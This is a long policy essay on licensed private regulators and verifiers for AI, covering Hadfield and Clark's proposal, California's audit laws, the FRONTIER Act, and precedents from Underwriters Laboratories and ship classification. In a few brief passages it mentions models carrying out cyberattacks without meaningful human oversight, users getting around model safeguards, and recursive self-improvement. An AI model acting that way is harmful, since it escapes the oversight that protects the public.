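This matters for frontier developers, who mostly want to sell the same model everywhere. Three of the seven regulators have licences in all three countries. If a fourth country joined, that number could stay the same or fall, but it could rise only if regulators changed their methods to win more licences. Hadfield and Clark argue that a global market has room for more regulators. This is plausible for companies that sell in different places, but a developer that sells everywhere would have fewer to choose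 from.

Makers of medical devices already use a system that resembles part of this example. Governments began trying to agree on common rules for the devices in 1992 and gave up on that approach in 2011. Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States now accept a single inspection by an approved private auditor, who checks a manufacturer against the standards of each country where it sells. Clark and Hadfield report that the number of participating manufacturers rose from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018, with 14 auditors approved or on probation. The system shows that governments can share private inspectors while keeping different rules. But governments set the standards, so it provides little evidence of whether private regulators would write good ones.

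### How the proposal changed between 2019 and 2026

The basic steps have hardly changed since Clark and Hadfield released their first version in December 2019. That version focused on AI safety, and its main worked example was a market to protect the AI models in commercial drones from adversarial attacks, which are deliberate attempts to make a model fail. Clark and Hadfield also suggested that companies could start voluntarily, before the government took over supervision. They illustrated how a regulator might work in many countries with an imaginary company, Search Oversight Inc., which would regulate search engines.

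By 2023, Hadfield and Clark had widened the argument from safety to AI governance in general. They put much more weight on the idea that AI disrupts existing regulation as well as creating new dangers. For example, regulators approve medical devices on the assumption that they will stay the same afterwards, but a device that uses AI may keep learning. Hadfield and Clark hoped people who work with such devices would start private regulators and find new ways to test the devices. This version already contained the seven regulators, but not the bioweapon example.

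The 2026 version added that example and a long discussion of China. In 2023, Hadfield and Clark wrote that the threat of revoking licences depended on governments keeping the market competitive. In 2026 they added that governments must also develop the technical expertise to evaluate what private regulators achieve, and they conceded that recruiting experts would remain a problem. The proposal therefore depends in part on governments overcoming the lag in expertise that it was meant to address.

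In all three versions, a poorer country can save money by relying on a richer country's oversight of the same regulators. In 2019 and 2023, Hadfield and Clark warned that if many governments did this, they might together spend too little on oversight. The 2026 version keeps the benefit but leaves out the warning, although the problem seems just as serious for frontier AI, where every country would be tempted to rely on the United States.

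### Dean Ball's voluntary version

Ball's "private governance" is a voluntary scheme designed only for frontier AI. The US government would license private standard-setting organizations to certify developers, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over misuse of their models. Developers without certification could still sell their models.

The government would also have a smaller role. *Liability for Misuse of Models*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, describes a plan with few restrictions on how the private bodies work, apart from occasional checks and regular reviews of their licences. The private bodies would therefore seem to have more say in how safe a model should be, which brings back some of the democratic deficit that Hadfield and Clark want to remove. Ball sees his plan as transitional and thinks a very different regime may be appropriate once the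 arrival of advanced AI has settled down. Hadfield and Clark don't present theirs as temporary.

Because Ball's version is voluntary, it works only if developers fear lawsuits enough to join. Suppose certification costs a developer $10 million a year, including the changes it has to make. The developer will join if it expects misuse lawsuits to cost $30 million a year, but not if it expects them to cost $3 million. The private bodies also have to keep the price of certification below what the protection is worth. A developer unhappy with strict requirements can leave Ball's scheme altogether, whereas under Hadfield and Clark's it can only move to another licensed regulator.

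A critic in The Dispatch points out that liability has to remain unpleasant enough to push companies into the scheme, so improving a badly designed liability law could remove their reason to join. The critic also fears that lawmakers would lose touch with the technology if they left its oversight to private bodies.

The plan may still be easier to pass than a compulsory one. Brundage, in *Dialogue with Dean Ball on his Private Governance Proposal*, thought it deserved serious consideration partly because AI policy is urgent and the plan might succeed in the political climate of the time. Developers would benefit from it, so they are less likely to oppose it. But people harmed when somebody misuses a certified model would generally lose the chance to recover damages from its developer.

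## What California, Connecticut and Congress have adopted

No American legislature has enacted a full regulatory market. In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws under which the state will approve AI auditors, but no developer has to hire one. Connecticut has chosen a pilot with up to five IVOs, and Virginia has chosen a study. Congress has not adopted anything yet, but a pending House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), comes closest to Hadfield and Clark's scheme because it would require the largest developers to hire a licensed IVO.

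| | Hadfield and Clark's scheme | California's two laws | FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who sets the outcomes? | Government | Nobody; auditors check compliance with other state laws | Congress, in one general principle |
| Who licenses? | Each government where a regulator works | Government Operations Agency | An under secretary in the Commerce Department |
| Must developers hire a verifier? | Yes | No | Only the largest |
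| Do verifiers write requirements? | Yes, and they can fine clients | They choose their own methods of assessment | They choose their methods and recommend changes |
| What expertise does the licensing office have? | Enough to evaluate the regulators' results | Advice from working groups | Advice from expert panels |

### California's voluntary verifiers

California's SB 813 allows the Government Operations Agency to designate an auditor as an IVO if the auditor has shown expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, as they would in a regulatory market. But the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require anyone to get an audit to develop or sell an AI system. The main incentive to buy one is that a court may treat it as relevant evidence if somebody sues the developer over harm.

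The law also sets no level of safety that AI systems must reach. The audits it covers check the controls a company needs to comply with other state laws. The most relevant of those laws, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to write and publish a safety framework. If a developer's framework is weak, an auditor could truthfully confirm that the developer follows it, and the public would be little safer.

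The agency must also write procedures for suspending IVOs that consider misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor records and doubts about competence, among other things. The list does not include harm caused by the systems an IVO has assessed, which in a regulatory market would be the main reason to lose a licence.

SB 813 became law in a changed form, as CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records, although LawAI's essay against letting developers hire their own referees describes it as a failed bill. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the bill's source and describes a January version that would have created an AI Standards and Safety Commission. The bill's title still included the commission when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analysed it for a July hearing. According to GovBuddy's summary,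 the commission would have supplied technical expertise on AI and charged fees to cover its costs. The final law instead gives the licensing work to a general administrative agency, so California dropped the part of the bill most likely to build the state's own knowledge of AI.

The agency will have to get much of its expertise from outside. The law requires it to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers probably know better than anyone which tests are feasible. But their employers would all benefit from tests that are easy to pass, so rivalry between the companies does little to offset that interest.

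The second law, AB 1405, is compulsory, but for auditors. From 1 January 2029, they must register with the same agency before selling audits of compliance with California's AI laws. Registration mostly requires disclosure. According to Mondaq, a publisher of legal commentary, auditors must list their certifications, describe their procedures and keep their reports for at least ten years. They may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the audited matter at the client within the previous twelve months. Ball, like Hadfield and Clark, relies on staff moving from AI companies to private regulators to supply expertise, and this last rule slightly restricts that movement.

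On 18 September, Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which moved the deadline for publishing the IVO criteria from January 2028 to 1 May 2027. For the auditor registry, Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027. The governor needed only nine days to change a timetable that the legislature had just approved, so the executive branch can evidently move quickly. The order also asked for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on stronger measures, including placing IVOs inside frontier companies and a government-verified "kill switch" for frontier models. If California made the placement of IVOs compulsory, it would address a gap in SB 813, which gives them no right to see a company's systems.

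Connecticut allows at most five IVOs, the low end of the five or ten regulators that Hadfield and Clark imagine one agency supervising. A state could learn from a small pilot how much work it takes to judge a verifier's methods before any developer's safety depends on that judgment. A small pilot would be a poorer test of competition, because a sixth applicant with a better method could not enter.

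### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with four colleagues from both parties. They took it from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The FRONTIER Act divides developers into three tiers, and each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it.

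| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main additional duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish a safety framework and pay for an outside audit every year |
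| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years | Hire a licensed IVO |

The computing threshold partly addresses Ball's complaint that such thresholds miss models improved by later training, because it counts the operations used in that training. But a developer must meet both financial tests to reach the top tier, so a company that spent $20 billion on AI in three years and earned $4 billion would not need an IVO, however capable its models were.

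The bill would also let the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If a better algorithm allowed a company to train a dangerous model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, half the threshold, the under secretary could do nothing to cover it. Congress would have to amend the law, which is the kind of delay the bill is supposed to reduce.

Only the top tier's outside check, by an IVO, comes close to private regulation. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to ask each new model twenty questions about biological weapons. The middle tier's annual auditor would check whether the developer asked them, while an IVO would have to decide whether twenty questions are enough. The auditor's work resembles ordinary compliance auditing, and it requires no licence, only "demonstrated competence".

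### How much risk is acceptable

The IVO would judge a developer against an outcome that Congress defines. The developer's safeguards must ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

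On the simplest reading, the definition weighs a model's expected benefits against its expected damage, each calculated by multiplying probability by size, so it allows more risk when the expected benefits are larger. A model with expected benefits of $50 billion and a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage would pass, since its expected damage is $10 billion. A model with the same risk but only $5 billion in expected benefits would fail.

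Hadfield and Clark's "high confidence" principle for biological weapons does not consider a model's benefits. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would have to estimate those benefits and decide how to weigh a faster cure for a disease against a small chance of a massacre. A red-teaming company has no particular expertise in such questions. They are also political, so leaving them to private verifiers would recreate much of the democratic deficit. The under secretary could narrow the IVOs' discretion through regulations, but would then have to answer these questions instead.

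### What an IVO could demand

An applicant for a licence would submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications, how it would prescribe corrections, and how it would keep its methods up to date. The under secretary would have to find every element of the plan adequate. The bill follows Hadfield and Clark closely in this respect.

The bill also reflects the argument about speed, since the under secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if new technology made its methods obsolete. Another ground for revocation is that models the IVO verified fail to reach the acceptable level of risk mitigation, though the IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. California has no comparable rule.

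An IVO would report at least every six months, and within seven days if it concluded that an earlier favourable finding no longer held. The developer would have fourteen days to respond to a regular report, and the IVO another seven to judge the response. These deadlines are much shorter than those for agency rules. The under secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing regulations. Developers would have to hire an IVO within a year after the first available one was licensed, so the duty would never begin if no applicant qualified. If officials took the full 180 days and then licensed an IVO immediately, the duty would begin about eighteen months after the bill became law.

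IVOs would have less power than Hadfield and Clark's private regulators. An IVO could recommend changes but could not fine a developer for ignoring them. Developers would face penalties of up to $1 million a day for refusing an IVO access or failing to submit a response, but the penalty clause does not mention rejecting the IVO's advice. The Commerce Department would have to settle in its regulations when corrective action is mandatory. If an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. The final decision in an emergency would therefore rest on the government's own judgment of the technical evidence.

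### Expertise in the licensing office

The bill sets fairly demanding requirements for the IVOs' expertise but almost none for the government's. Its licensing provisions create the post of under secretary but do not specify a budget or the number of technical staff. Developers' registration fees would cover only the cost of registration. Expert panels on particular catastrophic risks, which resemble the government group in Hadfield and Clark's bioweapon example, would help the under secretary, but the bill leaves the method of forming them to later regulations.

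Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether a market was developing, including how many IVOs had licences, whether they could meet demand, what kept newcomers out, and how independent they were from the AI industry. The sponsors apparently do not assume that the market will be competitive. The bill would also shield licensed IVOs from most lawsuits, which might persuade some firms to enter.

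### The arguments of sponsors and opponents

The Californian sponsors made little use of Hadfield and Clark's case. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that industry could not be expected to "grade its own homework". This is an argument for independence, which a public inspector would provide just as well as a private one. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, spoke of the need for guardrails. A summary from his office mentions expertise, but only as something IVOs must have. Neither sponsor seems to have argued at the signing that state officials knew too little to do the work themselves.

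Obernolte came closer to the argument about speed when he said, in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), that Congress must ensure "our regulatory framework keeps pace" without undermining innovation. But he does not appear to see private verifiers as a replacement for the government's own expertise, since in October he co-sponsored a bill to revive the technology assessment office that Congress defunded in 1995. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office*, the office could take on outside scientists and engineers for up to a year and would have to answer lawmakers' requests within fourteen days. It would advise legislators but would not help the Commerce Department judge an IVO's tests.

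Industry objections have focused on cost and conflicting state rules rather than on whether a private verifier would understand a frontier model better than an official. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, asked Connecticut's governor to veto SB 5, a broad AI bill, because it risked "a fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) also reports the group's estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the figure depends on the group's own assumptions.

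Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, cited the pacing problem in opposing the federal bill. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he told a panel, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). He was objecting to a three-year ban on state rules, although the sponsors' July summary mentions no such time limit. He argued more broadly that states can try different approaches and respond to new risks while Congress deliberates. Proponents of regulatory markets expect private regulators to experiment in this way, but fifty state legislatures might do some of that too.

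### The bill after the midterm elections

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Supporters hoped for a hearing in November 2026, but it is unclear whether one took place. Trahan spent part of that month rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not yet agreed to the changes. The new version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

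The other large change is that Trahan's revised outline of 19 November would let states keep stricter rules, so California could go further than Congress. The July version would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). California's two audit laws might well survive the July version, since their obligations fall on auditors, but a later law forcing developers to let IVOs into their offices probably would not.

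Democrats won control of the House in the November elections, and Frank Pallone of New Jersey is in line to chair the Energy and Commerce Committee, the first of the two committees (Keith, 2026, *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*). The current Congress ends in early January 2027. If it doesn't pass the bill before then, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

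## Underwriters Laboratories and ship classification societies as precedents

Private bodies have checked electrical goods, ships and steam boilers for more than a century, often with more technical knowledge than the governments that came to rely on them. Their history supports the premise that private regulators can obtain expertise, but gives less reason for optimism about competition between them. They also worked under conditions that a regulator of frontier AI would mostly lack.

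### Underwriters Laboratories

In 1893 Chicago held a world's fair in buildings made largely of plaster and jute, with miles of electrical wiring. Fire insurers had considered refusing to cover it because they could not judge the risk. They brought in William Merrill, a young electrical engineer who worked for an insurers' association in Boston. Merrill had already suggested to the association that somebody should test electrical equipment before it went on sale, but it had turned him down. In 1894, with backing from the Chicago insurers and some equipment makers, he founded the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories (UL).

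Underwriters Laboratories started small. *129 Years* (Brady, 2023) puts the value of the laboratory's first equipment at $350. In 1895 Merrill's team completed 75 tests on a budget of $3,000, or $40 a test, according to the organization's authorized history, *Engineering Progress* (Underwriters Laboratories, 2016). The National Board of Fire Underwriters, the insurers' national association, then paid for a larger laboratory. Merrill later put the insurers' total contribution at a quarter of a million dollars.

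UL's expertise came partly from hiring, as Merrill had laboratory training that hardly anyone else in the American electrical industry had, but most of it seems to have come from practice. Its engineers burned roofing in artificial gales, dropped heated safes and crashed car bumpers, and councils of outside specialists, many of them insurers, reviewed the findings. When UL criticized several standard automatic sprinklers, their makers came to see Merrill and began to fix the faults.

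From 1906, manufacturers could put a UL label on products that had passed UL's tests, and UL's inspectors visited their factories to check that later batches were as good as the tested sample. About half of the products submitted in this period passed, and in 1916 a test took a month on average. Label output rose from 50 million a year in 1915 to 50 million a month in 1923.

At first, no law required manufacturers to use UL. They wanted its label because insurers used it to judge risks and buyers trusted it. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, also built UL's results into its fire codes. When cities and states adopted those codes, UL's private judgments gained legal force.

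In 1917 UL separated its finances from the insurers' and began to fund itself with fees from manufacturers. This created the same conflict of interest that critics now see in schemes where AI developers pay their own verifiers. UL charged the same whether a product passed or failed, which reduced the conflict a little. Insurers also still relied on the label and would have lost money if labelled products kept catching fire, which probably mattered more. Underwriters Laboratories presents the change as a gain in independence, because some outsiders had suspected UL of serving the insurers' agenda.

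The insurers' interest in safety also had limits. Merrill's first official report, in March 1894, found that asbestos paper was fireproof but that its maker could not call it non-absorbent or an insulator. UL and other fire experts later helped to make asbestos popular in homes and schools, where it stopped fires but also killed people who inhaled it. UL was testing for fire risk, which cost its backers money within days of a failure, and not for a lung disease that appears decades later.

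### Fifteen years to license a competitor

The US government relied on UL long before it had a working procedure for checking it. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which Congress created in 1970 to protect people at work, accepted electrical equipment if a "nationally recognized testing laboratory" had approved it. Its rules named UL and Factory Mutual, another laboratory with insurance roots, as examples. Other laboratories could qualify in principle, but OSHA did not explain how until 1973, when it published a procedure for recognizing them. It never used that procedure, partly because of the cost.

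MET, a small laboratory in Baltimore, applied in 1974. *Lenny and Goliath* (In Compliance Magazine, 1995), which openly takes MET's side, describes what followed. The Federal Trade Commission complained to OSHA twice about the lack of competition. MET sued in 1982, and OSHA settled by promising new rules by March 1984. In a document from that year, the agency conceded that it had created a testing "duopoly". It then missed its deadline. MET sued again in 1987, and an irritated judge gave the agency 120 days.

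The resulting rule, published in the Federal Register (1988), removed the names of UL and Factory Mutual from 23 provisions and set criteria for any laboratory that wanted recognition. The laboratory must be able to test the equipment, control the use of its mark, be independent of manufacturers and employers, and have a procedure for complaints. OSHA recognized MET in May 1989, fifteen years after its first application.

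UL still had an advantage. As OSHA (1995) explained, the 1988 rule gave UL temporary recognition for five years, after which it had to apply for renewal. During that time, UL could start using a new test standard immediately, while MET had to wait for OSHA's approval, which could take months or years. OSHA then let the temporary recognition continue past its end date, so MET sued a third time. During the case, an OSHA auditor concluded that some UL programmes, which let manufacturers do part of the testing, seemed to go beyond what OSHA's rules allowed. The agency could hardly shut down a laboratory with at least 80% of the market. A month after the court ordered OSHA to finish its review of UL, the agency published a broader interpretation of the rules that accommodated such programmes. Nobody had shown that the programmes endangered workers, but OSHA's dependence on UL resembles the government's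 dependence on the credit rating agencies.

The programme has since become an ordinary licensing system. Intertek's *Testing and Certification in North America* (2020) counts 19 recognized laboratories. According to OSHA, each may certify products only against the test standards within its scope. The agency still revises the list of standards, as its *Modification to the List of Appropriate NRTL Program Test Standards* (2026) shows. It can also revoke a laboratory's recognition, as it did with Applied Research Laboratories in 2008 (ISHN's *OSHA revokes ARL's status as a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory*).

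This arrangement is probably the closest American precedent for licensed AI verifiers, because the government approves several private bodies and the manufacturer chooses and pays one of them. By 1995, competition had reduced prices and waiting times, and manufacturers could get several quotes. But the laboratories compete mainly to apply published standards, whereas Hadfield and Clark want private regulators to compete with different requirements and methods. UL had also built its expertise during the many decades when it had few serious rivals.

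The fifteen years also matter for the argument that private regulators can move faster than the government. They can do so only once they are licensed, and OSHA was slow to grant a licence even though electrical testing was by then a mature field.

### Ship classification societies

Marine insurers had a similar problem more than a century before the Chicago fair. Those who met at Lloyd's coffee house in London were asked to cover ships whose condition they did not know, so in 1760 they formed a committee to have the ships assessed. *Classification Societies* (2011), an explainer from the International Association of Classification Societies, describes the grades in the committee's early register. Hulls received a letter from A down to U, and equipment was rated good, middling or bad. The equipment grades later became 1, 2 and 3, which is where the expression "A1" comes from.

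Shipowners thought the insurers' grades were unfair and started their own register in 1799. The two registers competed until both were close to bankruptcy, and in 1834 they merged into Lloyd's Register of British and Foreign Shipping. The new society published rules for building and surveying ships the same year. Bureau Veritas had already opened in Antwerp, and before 1900, insurers and shipping interests in Italy, the United States, Norway, Germany and Japan had founded their own societies.

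Today shipyards and shipowners pay the classification societies' fees. A society's engineers review the plans of a new ship, and its surveyors attend the construction and the sea trials. Once the ship is in service, the surveyors return every year for a few hours to a few days, and every fifth year they do a longer survey that can take several weeks and include ultrasonic measurements of the steel. They examine samples rather than the whole ship. If the ship no longer complies with the society's rules, the society can suspend or withdraw its class.

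Classification societies learn from ship surveys. When surveyors find the same kind of crack in many hulls, the engineers can change the rule that allowed it. IACS says that societies typically base their rules on research and long experience with many types of ship. It also insists that a certificate is not a warranty of safety, since the society does not control how the crew runs the ship between surveys.

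Shipowners found it hard to do without classification because insurers, lenders and the companies that hire ships expected it. Governments then gave it a more formal role. Under international treaties, the country where a ship is registered, called its flag state, must ensure that the ship meets safety rules. Many flag states have too few surveyors for their ships, so they delegate the work to the societies. The main treaty on safety at sea also recognizes the societies' own rules.

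For oil tankers and bulk carriers, the arrangement is much like Hadfield and Clark's. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, sets goals for hull strength, and the societies write the detailed rules to meet them. But in December 2005 the members of IACS deliberately stopped competing on those rules and adopted a common set, so an owner who wanted thinner steel could not get it by moving to another member. IACS's *Annual Review 2024* (2025) credits a "dramatic improvement in casualty statistics" partly to the common rules, along with stricter surveys and better coatings. IACS is judging its own work, so this is weak evidence of how much the rules contributed.

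The market is also concentrated. IACS has twelve members, and its figures imply that they classed about 94% of the world's tonnage and 78% of its ships in 2024. More than 50 other societies class the rest, mostly smaller ships.

### Detentions and wrecks

Governments have an independent way to check the societies, because inspectors in the ports a ship visits can board it and detain it if it is unsafe. European countries and Canada coordinate these inspections under an agreement called the Paris MoU, which publishes results for each society. Detentions count against a society when the defects behind them are ones it should have caught. Deutsche Flagge's *Ranking*, from the German flag authority, explains that this requires the society to have inspected the ship shortly before. The 2015 edition of Paris MoU's *Port State Control* includes these results:

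| Society | Inspections | Detentions | Detentions per 1,000 inspections | Limit for the top grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DNV GL | 5,992 | 2 | 0.3 | 102 |
| Lloyd's Register | 12,009 | 9 | 0.7 | 214 |
| Bureau Veritas | 11,366 | 31 | 2.7 | 202 |
| Nippon Kaiji Kyokai | 7,414 | 27 | 3.6 | 128 |
| Russian Maritime Register | 3,704 | 19 | 5.1 | 60 |

The Russian society's rate was about seven times that of Lloyd's Register, but both were far below the limit for the top grade, so the grade identifies poor societies without rewarding the best ones. Owners or flag states that want to compare good societies have to look at the rates. The Liberian Registry's *Recognized Organizations* does something similar for the societies Liberia employs, comparing each one's detention rate with the average for Liberian ships.

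The gap between IACS members and other societies is easier to see. Marine Link's *INTERCARGO Members Perform Well on Deficiencies* (2023) reports figures from an association of bulk carrier owners showing that inspectors found an average of 1.69 defects per inspection on bulk carriers classed by IACS members, and 4.31 on the others. This doesn't prove that stricter societies make ships safer, because owners who neglect their ships may prefer a lenient society, and a ship's age also affects its condition. But the first explanation would mean that some owners shop for leniency, which is what critics of regulatory markets fear.

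Good average results did not prevent two disasters. The tanker *Erika* broke in two off Brittany in December 1999 and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. RINA, an Italian member of IACS, had classed the ship since it left Bureau Veritas in 1998. In November 2002 the *Prestige*, classed by the American Bureau of Shipping, broke up off north-western Spain and spilled about three times as much. French courts convicted RINA over the *Erika*, but Spain lost its case against the American Bureau of Shipping in the United States.

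The European Union had set minimum standards for the societies in 1994. After the *Erika*, it made port inspections stricter for older tankers and gave the European Commission the power to suspend a society's recognition for a poor safety record. It also created the European Maritime Safety Agency, whose staff visit and inspect the societies. In 2009 it added fines of up to 5% of a society's turnover and required the societies to set up an independent body to assess their quality systems. A new international body took over that role in 2024.

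The EU kept the private societies but had public inspectors check their offices and the ships they had approved. It did this only after oil from two wrecks had reached the beaches, more than two centuries after the first register. Insurers had created classification to protect themselves against losing ships and cargoes. People who fished for a living off Brittany and Galicia had no say in which society a tanker's owner hired. Two wrecks are not enough to show that classification protects outsiders less well than it protects insurers, but we would expect it to, because shipowners chose and paid the societies.

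### Steam boilers

In the early nineteenth century steamboat boilers exploded often, and engineers disagreed about why. A popular theory was that overheated water turned into explosive gas. In 1830 the US government paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to investigate. Its researchers built a small boiler with glass windows to watch the water, and also tested the strength of boiler metals. In their 1836 report, they rejected the gas theory and blamed more ordinary causes such as too much pressure, too little water and bad materials. Congress passed a weak law in 1838 and a stronger one, with federal inspectors, in 1852.

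Boilers on land remained largely unregulated. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sold insurance together with regular inspections, so it earned more when its inspectors prevented explosions. Massachusetts wrote detailed legal rules for boilers in 1907, after an explosion at a shoe factory killed 58 people. Other states began to write different rules, and manufacturers wanted a single set. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published its boiler code in 1915, and states gradually made it law.

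Boiler research only partly supports Hadfield and Clark's view that the public sector is unlikely to invent new regulatory technology. A private institute did the experiments, but the government paid for them when companies had little reason to fund research that their competitors could use for free.

### Conditions for success and frontier AI

All these bodies could learn from frequent, visible failures. UL's newsletter carried page after page of electrocutions and electrical fires, and half of the products it tested failed. When boilers exploded or ships sank, inspectors could usually find out why.

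Lesser failures of AI systems are common too, so a private regulator could quickly learn how users get around a model's safeguards, much as UL learned how irons overheat. Catastrophes would be harder to learn from because they are rare. Suppose one frontier developer has a strict regulator and a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, while another has a lenient regulator and a 3% chance. After ten years there is still a 67% chance that neither has caused one, and their records would look equally good. The regulator would have to assume that small failures predict large ones. This was reasonable for boilers, because the same pressure that made a seam leak could burst it. Nobody has yet shown that a chatbot's minor lapses predict how useful it would be to a terrorist.

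Hadfield and Clark warn against treating AI like older machinery. Engineers have learned to test an internal combustion engine fairly well, they argue, because it does what its designer intended in uses the designer foresaw. Similarly, UL could decide how to test an electric iron because it knew how people used irons. An AI model, however, learns its behaviour from data, and its uses are open-ended.

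Insurers kept the testing honest in the older systems. A fire insurer that accepted a worthless test would soon be paying for burned buildings, so it wanted accurate results even when manufacturers did not. In most electrical fires, the person who bought the faulty product also owned the building and held the insurance policy. A frontier model, however, might harm millions of people who never dealt with its developer, and no insurer has enough capital to pay for a pandemic. Requiring developers to buy liability insurance could recreate some of the pressure for accurate testing, but only up to the amount an insurer could cover. The public would bear any loss beyond that, and the government would have to provide the scrutiny that fire insurers once provided out of self-interest.

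The older bodies also had many clients to learn from. If the twelve members of IACS divided their ships equally, each would class about 4,800. When a weld failed on one ship, the society could check hundreds of similar ships for the same fault. A regulator of frontier AI might examine a handful of models a year. It could run a million tests on each, which a ship surveyor cannot do, but those tests might all miss the same problem, so they are no substitute for experience with hundreds of different designs.

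The analogy works much better for AI in ordinary businesses, where Hadfield and Clark find most of their examples. Banks approve fraudulent payments every day, and employers screen thousands of job applicants. A private regulator could count the errors, compare its clients and improve its methods within months. Banks also lose money on fraud, so they want tests that find it. Employers have less incentive to test for discrimination in hiring, because rejected applicants bear most of the harm, but the data would still exist.

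For frontier models, supporters of private testing rely more on the general point that specialist companies can build skills governments lack. Hadfield and Clark cite a 2024 *Wall Street Journal* essay by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as a sign that industry is ready. Schmidt had long wanted to leave AI regulation to the industry, but in the essay he favoured a market in AI testing companies. UL began with $350 of equipment and became a national institution, which shows that such companies can start small and become expert.

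These precedents also show how slowly technical oversight can develop. UL started its label service twelve years after its first report. The engineers' boiler code came 79 years after the Franklin Institute's report, although much of that delay was political. AI companies have better tools and more money, and they can repeat an experiment overnight, but AI models also change faster than boilers did. OpenAI's language models went from GPT-2 to GPT-5 between the first and latest versions of Hadfield and Clark's proposal. A boiler inspector in 1860 could still use what the Franklin Institute had learned in 1836, but an AI regulator may spend three years perfecting a test and then find that it no longer works on the models it has to evaluate.

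## The AI safety institutes and whether governments can hire AI experts

Several governments have built up their own AI expertise. Britain founded what is now the AI Security Institute in November 2023, and the United States set up a similar body, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The European Union created an AI Office to help apply its AI Act. These bodies are relevant to the first premise of the argument for regulatory markets, that government cannot obtain the expertise it needs to regulate AI directly. Britain's experience counts against this premise, at least for frontier models. The American experience suggests that keeping such a body funded, led and free to publish is harder than finding people who want to work there.

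### How Britain recruited

The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, and several of its leaders came from the companies whose models it tests. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer for much of 2026, previously led the governance team at OpenAI. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The institute also recruited from within government. Adam Beaumont, interim director before Henry de Zoete, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

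The institute did not try to match what AI companies pay. In 2025 it advertised research posts at roughly £65,000 to £145,000 a year, including a technical allowance on top of an ordinary civil service salary. That is far more than most officials earn, but a leading AI company may pay a senior researcher several times as much. Fixed-term contracts probably made the lower pay easier to accept, because a researcher could spend a few years in government and then return to industry, but they also mean that the institute has to keep replacing people.

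Some of the AI Security Institute's other attractions for recruits cost little money. Its staff can examine certain models before their public release, which few university researchers can do. In an August 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, the institute promised candidates direct lines to the prime minister's office and work with frontier developers. It also tells recruits that its unusual structure within government lets it "operate like a startup".

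The institute had money as well. According to Mint's *AI oversight*, the government gave it £240 million in 2025, and its annual budget is about £66 million. That is £660,000 for each of its 100 technical staff, although the budget also has to cover computing and other employees. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that ministers promised another £120 million in October 2026, nearly two years' spending at the present rate.

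This is good evidence that a government can hire AI experts if it wants them enough, but weaker evidence that it could hire them in large numbers. The institute's work appeals especially to people who worry about catastrophic risks and will accept lower pay to reduce them. A tax authority that offered the same salaries to check its own software might get far fewer applications.

### What the institute's tests found

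The institute's tests are better evidence of the quality of its staff's work than their impressive former employers are. According to the annual report of DSIT, the science ministry that then housed the institute, it tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, though that count shows little about how good the tests were.

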